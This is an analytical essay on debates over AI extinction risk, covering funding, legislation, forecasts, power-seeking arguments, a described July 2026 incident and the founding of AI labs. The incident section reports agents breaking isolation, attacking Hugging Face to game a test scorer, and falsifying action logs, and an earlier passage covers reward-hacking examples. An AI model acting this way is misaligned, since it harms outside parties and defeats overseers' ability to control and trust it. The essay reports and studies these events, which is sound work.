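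The little evidence about such foundations suggests the opposite. In August 2023, a few months after the open letter, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League another $1.33 million for three years, or about $443,000 a year, almost four times the annual rate of the 2021 grant. It also gave DAIR $1.1 million for two years, or $550,000 a year, up from about $333,000 a year previously. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Alarm about extinction may even have helped by making AI something foundations felt they had to fund.

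These are a handful of grants to well-known groups. Foundations also often take months to approve a grant, so the August decisions may be weak evidence of the mood that spring. Nor do they include government money, where a trade-off is more likely because one ministry may have to pay for both kinds of research from a fixed budget. A trade-off is also more likely inside AI companies. Müller and Spielkamp suspect that research on long-term risk takes up much of the money for alignment, and that too little goes to dangers such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions.

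It therefore remains unclear whether funding for catastrophic risk takes money from work on present harms. Researchers could test this fairly with the records of donors who receive applications for both kinds of work, by checking whether proposals on discrimination or labour became less likely to succeed as the same donor spent more on catastrophic risk. The donors would have to share those records, including rejected applications.

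### Legislation

Swoboda and colleagues think the legislative record is evidence against the critics. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it did not address the dangers of smaller models. The British government did concentrate on extreme risks at its AI Safety Summit in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues compare this to a climate summit that leaves out local air pollution.

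Newsom's decisions a year later fit that argument less well. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which concerns catastrophic risks, and vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire workers. But he also signed a law on companion chatbots, and he objected to the workplace bill because he thought it was too broad, an objection he would have had without SB 53. Silva and Oduro treat new laws in California and New York as evidence that politicians have turned away from present harms. Those laws show that legislation now covers catastrophic risk, but not that it has stopped covering anything else.

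Other legislators have continued to deal with present harms. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and most emotion recognition at work and in schools. It places duties on companies whose systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. A separate chapter covers "systemic risks" from the most capable general models. In the United States, Illinois banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment in 2024, and the following year Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes.

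When such laws have run into trouble, the reason has usually been the cost of compliance. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and postponed it a year later, after companies complained that it would be hard and expensive to follow. Fear of extinction played no obvious part. When a bill that AI ethics researchers support stalls, the most likely reason is opposition from the businesses that would have to obey it.

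The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act's rules for general models is a better example for the critics. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers should assess. The final version, in July 2025, dropped discrimination from the main list, which now has four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers still have to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

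Defenders of the change can say that discrimination mostly happens when people use a model for purposes such as hiring, which other parts of the Act cover. The critics can answer that a bias in one model may spread to thousands of products, and that the model's developer is in the best position to find it.

These laws weaken the claim that legislators have stopped dealing with present harms, but particular rules might still have been stronger if nobody had talked about extinction. Researchers could use the successive drafts of the European code, and the comments that companies and campaigners submitted on them, to find out who wanted discrimination taken off the main list and why. For the American states, they could record the subject, committee time and outcome of every AI bill, and check whether bills on discrimination or surveillance did worse in sessions when the same committees considered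 catastrophic risk.

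## Is research on AI extinction risk sound?

Legislators should decide how much attention to give extinction partly by how likely it is, and informed people disagree enormously about that. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that this is "a made-up risk" and compared it to the chance that aliens will land tomorrow. The comparison is unfair because several companies are spending billions of dollars to develop advanced AI.

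### Probabilities of doom

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from records of millions of similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from tested laws of physics. Nobody has records of other species that built superintelligent machines, or a tested model of what such machines would do. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates are personal judgements that look scientific because they are numbers.

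A 2022 forecasting tournament supports the critics. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on short-term questions about politics and economics, gave 0.38 per cent. The two groups argued for months and hardly changed their estimates. The superforecasters' record is only a weak reason to prefer their figure, because nobody has a record on questions that take eighty years to resolve.

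People also mean different things by "doom". *Varieties of doom* says its author used to put the probability of doom at 12 per cent in conversation, while warning that the word lumps several ideas together. Someone who means extinction and someone who means machines ruling over contented humans might both give that figure.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a forum post, concludes that people should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. That goes too far, since a government that ignores a risk in effect treats it as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor offer better advice: choose policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. A law requiring companies to report when they lose control of a system would pass this test, but a permanent ban on advanced AI would not.

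### The singularity hypothesis

Many estimates of extinction risk from AI depend on assumptions about what will happen once AI can do AI research. The singularity hypothesis is the view that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than any human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), Thorstad argued that defenders of the hypothesis assume a rate of growth they have not justified.

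An equation from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shows what is at issue. If *I* is a system's intelligence, then:

d*I*/d*t* = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve further. If the system does all the work itself, optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. In that case, intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time under the equation.

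Thorstad thinks improvements usually get harder to make, because people find the easy ideas first. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains. A single bottleneck, such as a slow experiment, can also hold back progress no matter how quickly everything else improves.

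These are good reasons to doubt an explosion but weaker reasons to doubt rapid progress. Chips kept improving for decades because companies hired more researchers, and a company that could copy an AI researcher would need only more computers to add more. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, progress before 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Even without a singularity, millions of copies of a system slightly cleverer than people might be dangerous enough to cause extinction, though people would have more time to respond.

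### From wanting power to taking over

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. Pursuing such things is called power-seeking. People who fear AI argue that it could seek power until humanity permanently lost control of its future.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given a careful version of this argument. He claims that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He also claims that agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to use, that some with the wrong goals will seek power over people, and that this will escalate until humanity is completely disempowered, which would be an existential catastrophe.

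Thorstad replies that defenders of this argument run together three claims of very different strength:

| Claim | What it says about AI | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Goal realisation | Power would help many agents achieve their goals | Money would help most people |
| Goal pursuit | Many agents are likely to seek some power | Most people work for money |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | Many agents are likely to seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity | Very few people try to rule the world |

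He rejects the step to the last row. Money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues only that the leading arguments fail to show that AI would lack similar scruples, not that it would have them.

One of those arguments starts from mistakes in training. In one experiment, a simulated agent rewarded for seeing no dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent learned to collect keys when it should have used them to open chests. Thorstad accepts such examples but points out that they involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand much of what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research.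 GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

But a model's answer to a moral question is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 even though their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried a more mathematical approach in 2021. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off or enter a room where it can choose between two other outcomes. The three outcomes can be ranked in six ways, and being switched off comes first in only two of them, so the agent does better to stay on in the other four. If the room contained ten outcomes, staying on would be better in ten out of every eleven rankings. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result and conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

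Thorstad objects that an agent might keep its options open to save whales. He also imagines engineers adding "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has more outcomes than the room, the theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there, so adding it would be an easy way to make them safe. But if a clever agent would notice that the sheep-counting outcomes are all much the same, the number of outcomes is little help in predicting what it will do.

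He adds that agents do not get their values by shuffling numbers among possible actions. As an example, he says he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he nearly became one. Listing more crimes he could commit would not make him more likely to commit them.

Thorstad's objections show that the argument for extinction can't rest on the theorem. But he attacks a claim about a wide range of agents, and a single sufficiently powerful system with bad goals might be enough to cause extinction. Someone who relies on that possibility has to explain how training would produce such a system, so evidence about real systems matters more than the theorem. Turner still thinks the danger is large. According to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*,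 Turner puts the chance of doom at 25 per cent, although he thinks research on giving AI the right goals is going better than expected.

### Alexander's reply to Pinker

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long distrusted arguments with many steps. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that people who fear AI build chains of abstract reasoning from "one dubious assumption after another". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a milder version of this criticism. The reviewer agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, but wishes Yudkowsky and Soares had spelled out and defended their other assumptions.

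In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined but published an open letter, and Alexander replied. Pinker first argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that people can extrapolate from animals to humans to superintelligent machines. He says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

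Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if the word "intelligent" is vague in close cases. He cites research in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to programming. He also recalls a joke paper from 2017 that "proved" machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person. Alexander expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no reason for that to happen just below the human level.

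Alexander is right that people can compare the intelligence of different systems. But the 80 per cent figure describes existing models and tests, so it can't show how far the trend will continue. Pinker's point about experiments also holds, because a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist still has to wait for the mice to grow. Thorstad makes a similar point about bottlenecks.

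Greater intelligence also doesn't determine what a machine would try to do. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on Pinker's letter, describes his objection to the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. He thinks such scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Thorstad rejects a similar inference, and a graph of rising test scores can't show whether greater intelligence would bring such a desire.

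Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than the tone of their exchange suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight and human control. Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent, wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Independent oversight makes sense on either view, but the case for a slowdown depends much more on how likely extinction is.

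### Forecasts that failed

Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that Pinker, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that early models could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there, but GPT-4, released in 2023, could.

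Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Leading systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

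People who fear AI have made bad forecasts too. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he thought it would probably destroy humanity. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do their job better within five years. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear that people would misuse it, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

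The sceptics' mistakes are a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI cannot do something, but a poor guide to the risk of extinction, which also depends on what AI systems try to do and whether people can stop them. When the tournament's organisers checked the short-term forecasts, they found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy and how much they worried about extinction.

### Can anyone prove them wrong?

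A researcher worried about AI can explain a chatbot's good behaviour by saying that it is hiding its aims or is still too weak to act on them, and can say that she expected any bad behaviour. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this kind of complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and add that AI safety has no standard argument for critics to answer. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have an interest in the outcome. A commenter on their essay objects that it is unfair to dismiss an argument merely because it is not empirical. The objection is reasonable, since nobody can run an experiment on extinction, but researchers can test many of the steps that could lead to it, and they should say beforehand which results would change their minds.

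Ahmed and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper in *First Monday* that community-building and research in AI safety reinforce each other. Like-minded people judge much of the work, so an idea can become accepted without convincing anyone who rejects its premises, and researchers may have little incentive to try.

The field has engaged with some criticism. Coefficient Giving, which published Carlsmith's argument in 2021, also published reviews of it. Nate Soares put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at over 75 per cent, while Thorstad put it at 0.00002 per cent. The International AI Safety Report lists Kapoor among its writers and Narayanan among its senior advisers. Safety researchers now publish over a thousand papers a year at leading conferences. But conference reviewers mostly check experiments on existing models, and those checks don't establish that the longer argument for extinction is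 sound.

A writer at Talking Points Memo finds effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (ERL) largely absurd and is uneasy that so many people who fear AI come from these movements. But the writer warns that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

### The July intrusion

The best evidence that AI agents can escape their developers' control comes from OpenAI's own tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers found during six days at the company. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety group.

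In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions and succeeded on a small scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the findings, describes one agent that judged the attack malicious and declined to take part.

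This account may be incomplete. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the inquiry to one week of an incident that lasted two months. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They did not notice the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

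Even so, the incident shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale, ignore limits they recognise and try to conceal what they have done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR had already documented 44 incidents in May in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

The intrusion also weakens Pinker's objection. Trying to pass a test was enough to make the agents attack a company, so they did not need a desire to dominate anyone. But nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents wanted lasting power over people. The incident is good evidence for the second claim in Thorstad's table but much weaker evidence for the third.

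thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls the incident "exactly what has been predicted". That is largely fair, since safety researchers had warned for years that AI would cheat on tests and evade controls. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, whereas instrumental convergence usually leads people to expect an agent to protect its own chances of success. A defender can reply that the agents had a common goal. If self-protection and self-sacrifice both count as confirmation, though, the theory predicts very little.

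### Why the incidents do not give a probability

Cotra wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her judgement of how serious the incident was, not the probability of a takeover. Nobody knows whether the second half would be harder than the first.

Counting incidents doesn't solve the problem. None of METR's 44 incidents ended in catastrophe. If each had the same chance of doing so, that chance could be zero. But if it were 6.6 per cent, 44 incidents would still pass without a catastrophe about one time in twenty, and the next 44 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The record therefore rules out very little, even if future incidents resemble past ones, and they may not, because future systems will probably be more capable and safeguards may improve.

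An incident can still give people a reason to change their estimates. Someone who thinks the July intrusion was three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one should triple her odds of catastrophe. An estimate of 1 per cent would rise to about 3 per cent, and one of 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. But people can't work out from the incident which estimate to start from, and the factor of three is itself a guess.

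More useful evidence would show how far such agents would go. METR wants investigators to find out whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Researchers could repeat the test in a sealed simulation where an agent can succeed only by taking lasting control of other people's systems or by hurting someone. Both sides should write down their predictions first. If agents that cheat freely nearly always stop short of these acts, Thorstad's doubts would look stronger. If more capable agents are more likely to go through with them, sceptics would lose one of their best replies. A reassuring result would count for less than an alarming one, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, according to Bengio and colleagues.

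## Did people who feared AI speed its development?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, whose founders started it partly because they feared AI. The Economist's editorial in the Hindustan Times criticizes effective altruists for helping to start OpenAI and Anthropic. They thought that people who understood the dangers should control the technology, but according to the editorial, the extra competition has "probably accelerated" it. Gebru and Torres blame a wider group than effective altruists for the race to AGI. Some AI safety researchers are angrier than these critics because they think the race could kill everyone.

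Elon Musk thinks that co-founding OpenAI, from which Anthropic later split, unintentionally sped up the AI race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

The founders' fear seems to have been real. Scott Alexander points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Astral Codex Ten) that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, years before he had a company to promote. That is a good answer to people who call the warnings marketing, but it doesn't rebut the charge that the founders sped up AI development, because that charge assumes they meant what they said.

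### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. That August, Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute, which Peter Thiel helped to fund. Hassabis had spent a year planning how to win Thiel over. According to Business Insider, he went to a party at Thiel's house and talked about chess. Thiel met the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

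LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, also lists Musk and Jaan Tallinn among DeepMind's early owners. Tallinn has said that his fund invested only in the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Legg was worried too, and told LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his biggest concern for the century, just ahead of an engineered disease.

This early money may have mattered a lot. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post on an investor's blog, quotes Hassabis saying initial funding was "very hard" to find, which is unsurprising for a company with no product. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably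 teasing a critic, but he helped start OpenAI and should know what influenced that decision.

### A rival to Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $400 million. Musk already thought that Google's co-founder Larry Page cared too little about safety. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that he had wanted a counterpoint to Google and that Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*).

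Court records show that the plan began with an email from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman thought that people almost certainly could not stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit, which would "aggressively support all regulation". In November he added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published.

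Hassabis thought the new laboratory would make things worse, and in January 2016 he warned Musk that giving AI away to everyone might "increase the risk to the world", as Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that the company could share less as it neared AGI, and that openness helped it recruit in the meantime.

The founders also feared one another. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk, on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, that they shared his worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" and were now afraid Musk might do the same. Anyone who thinks AGI is too dangerous to leave to the people already building it has a reason to start another laboratory. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and launched xAI in 2023. AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that the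 judge in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission remarked on his decision to build a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks. The jury rejected the lawsuit.

Effective altruists' money came to OpenAI in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years. The grant gave Holden Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on "advancing the state of the art". It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on risk, so it wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety. It also disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties to Daniela Amodei and to Dario Amodei, who was then a researcher at OpenAI.

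OpenAI (2024) says its nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant was perhaps a fifth of the total. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

### The split that created Anthropic

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and colleagues published a paper on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power increase. An investor could now estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying for it. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of that year, after disputes over safety and commercial pressure, and founded Anthropic in 2021.

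Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried bought non-voting shares for about $500 million, months before his fraud came to light.

| Laboratory | Early money from people in or near these movements | Later money from large companies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | About $2.25 million from Thiel, plus stakes held by Tallinn and Musk | Google pays over $400 million in 2014 |
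| OpenAI | $38 million from Musk, $30 million from Open Philanthropy | Microsoft invests $1 billion in 2019 |
| Anthropic | Most of a $124 million round, then about $500 million from Bankman-Fried | Amazon and Google commit billions in 2023 |

### Would others have built it anyway?

Tallinn says that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised money from ordinary venture capitalists, and that he spends what he earns from AI on making it safer. He is probably right about the venture capitalists, because by 2021 investors had seen GPT-3 and were eager to back the people who had built it. But investors had turned DeepMind away in 2010, so the same defence is much weaker for DeepMind's first backers.

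Even in 2021, a worried investor could offer a company an endorsement as well as money. Safety-minded engineers may have been more willing to join a company that Tallinn and Moskovitz had backed. Wei Dai, a cryptographer long active on LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest partly because he did not want to signal approval. Tallinn also concedes that people who share the same fears tend to reason alike, so each may be right that the company would manage without him, although it might have struggled if all of them had refused.

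People who were not worried about AI also developed the technical ideas. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published a version of scaling laws that December, two years before OpenAI published its own. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021.

But neither company did much with these advantages. Google kept LaMDA away from the public and treated chatbots as an emergency only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Karen Hao argues that Chinese companies would not have taken this path without OpenAI either. Huawei and the South Korean company Naver built models of GPT-3's size within about a year of its publication, which shows how quickly others could follow once they knew the method worked but is little evidence of when they would have tried it on their own.

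One of the techniques behind ChatGPT came from safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human preferences. People compare two of a system's outputs, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and the system is trained to produce outputs that program rates highly. The researchers hoped to give machines goals that are hard to write down. When OpenAI applied the method to language models, it made them better behaved and much easier to sell. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

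### What the influence achieved

Defenders also say that careful people at the leading companies can set standards and do research that outsiders can't. They argue that if everyone who worried about AI refused to work on it, people who did not worry would build it. One commenter on *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, a 2024 forum discussion, describes Anthropic's strategy as becoming important enough that other companies copy its safety practices.

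Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but at first held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. ChatGPT then set one off, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In a fundraising document that leaked the following month, Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. A year later it advertised Claude 3 as better than GPT-4. The commenter thought that a slight lead over a year-old model would hardly speed up the race, though another replied that perceptions may matter more than the facts.

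The competition now clearly affects what the companies do. *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI set its newest model to work on a famous unsolved maths problem in September 2026 after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved one. This is direct evidence that one laboratory spurs on the other, though it concerns a single project.

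Anthropic's safety policy is the best example of a standard that spread. In September 2023 the company promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published policies of their own. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Pausing alone might well achieve little. But Anthropic had joined the race hoping to influence its rivals, and it was now refusing to stop because of what they were doing.

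Board seats have done less than Open Philanthropy hoped. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The promise to support all regulation has also fallen short, given the political group that Brockman helped to fund. WVIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) names Marc Andreessen as another of the group's founders.

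Events in 2026 give the defenders more examples to cite. In June Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced development, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and scrapped a planned release in September because the model seemed too dangerous in tests. Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness* quotes Amodei as writing that "we must slow the pace". Rival chief executives answered him within days, though they would probably have ignored a professor. But Amodei wrote a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, and WVIA credits Coxon with prompting the calls to slow down, so some of the influence may have come from someone who left.

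Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who says the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to defend people against other AI, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. His argument is much like Altman's in 2015, except that laboratories founded by people worried about AI now make some of the AI he wants protection from.

Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025, gives the most careful defence. He thinks that a leading company can share evidence of danger and show others how to test for it, and that these benefits outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. He feels worse when he imagines the present world without Anthropic, though he is "less sure than I'd like to be". But that imagined world still includes OpenAI and Google. The charge is that people worried about AI helped start the race,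 so the fairer comparison is with a world in which they had not backed DeepMind in 2010 or founded OpenAI in 2015.

### Why the size of the effect is unknown

Nobody can rerun the past fifteen years without the people who feared AI, and the laboratories that had no ties to them aren't a clean comparison, because they learned from the ones that did. For example, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*, Musk admitted at the trial that xAI "partly" distils OpenAI's models, which means it trains its own models on their answers. The seven-month gap between Chinese and American models shows how long it takes to follow a leader.

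Speeding up AI also doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous. Suppose worried founders brought powerful AI forward by three years, and each extra year of preparation would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Their safety work would then have to lower it by 1.5 points to make up for the lost time. Nobody knows either number, and a year lost in 2012 may have mattered less than a year lost now, because researchers then had no language models worth studying.

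Some defenders add that a later start would have been more dangerous because chips would have kept improving, so the first company to try a very large model might have made a sudden leap. That is possible, but AI companies' own spending has funded much of the growth in chip production, and without it there would have been less unused computing power.

Company archives probably hold better evidence. The charge would be stronger if Google refused its researchers' requests for large language models in 2019 but approved similar ones after GPT-3, and weaker if Google or Baidu had already set aside the money. The investors who rejected DeepMind could say whether they were close to agreeing. Open Philanthropy also planned yearly reviews of whether its partnership with OpenAI had changed anything OpenAI did.

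Studying researchers' careers would also help answer the question. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, and someone could find out how many joined OpenAI because they feared AI and what other offers they had. Amodei had already worked at Baidu and Google, so he might have pursued larger models at either. Recollections need checking against letters and emails from the time, because people who made fortunes from AI have a motive to believe it would have arrived just as soon without them.

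## Does a small group of donors steer research and policy?

Donors who fear AI once funded AI laboratories, but now they mostly pay people outside them. They fund much of the research on AI's dangers and many of the groups that advise governments. According to Khaleej Times, David Sacks calls these groups part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Five years earlier, two existential risk researchers had complained about money and influence in the field.

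### A complaint from inside the field

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that the best-known work on existential risk follows a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being.

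These values affect what researchers count as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. A nuclear war that kills everyone meets this definition, but so does a future in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology.

Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree with this view. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians are only some of these. They acknowledge that an unusual view may still be right, but object that a small and unrepresentative group is using it to recommend policies for everyone. For example, someone who regards lost technology as a catastrophe has a reason to keep developing dangerous technology and look for ways to make it safe,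 while someone with other values might prefer to stop developing it.

Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to give one person the power to launch its nuclear weapons. They cite a study in which natural disasters killed more people where governments used more emergency powers, after adjusting for the size of the disaster.

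They want researchers to consider how likely a disaster is separately from which futures are worth having. They also want researchers to study what makes societies vulnerable as well as the hazards themselves, as climate scientists do. Under their proposal, citizens' assemblies would then judge the field's policy recommendations.

Part of the case for democracy is a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the best individuals. But their model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution. The result is a reason to ask historians as well as virologists how a pandemic might unfold. It doesn't show that a varied group will choose better between safety and liberty, because people disagree about how much each is worth. A better argument for assemblies is that people who would bear a risk should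 have a say in it, even if they reason no better than experts.

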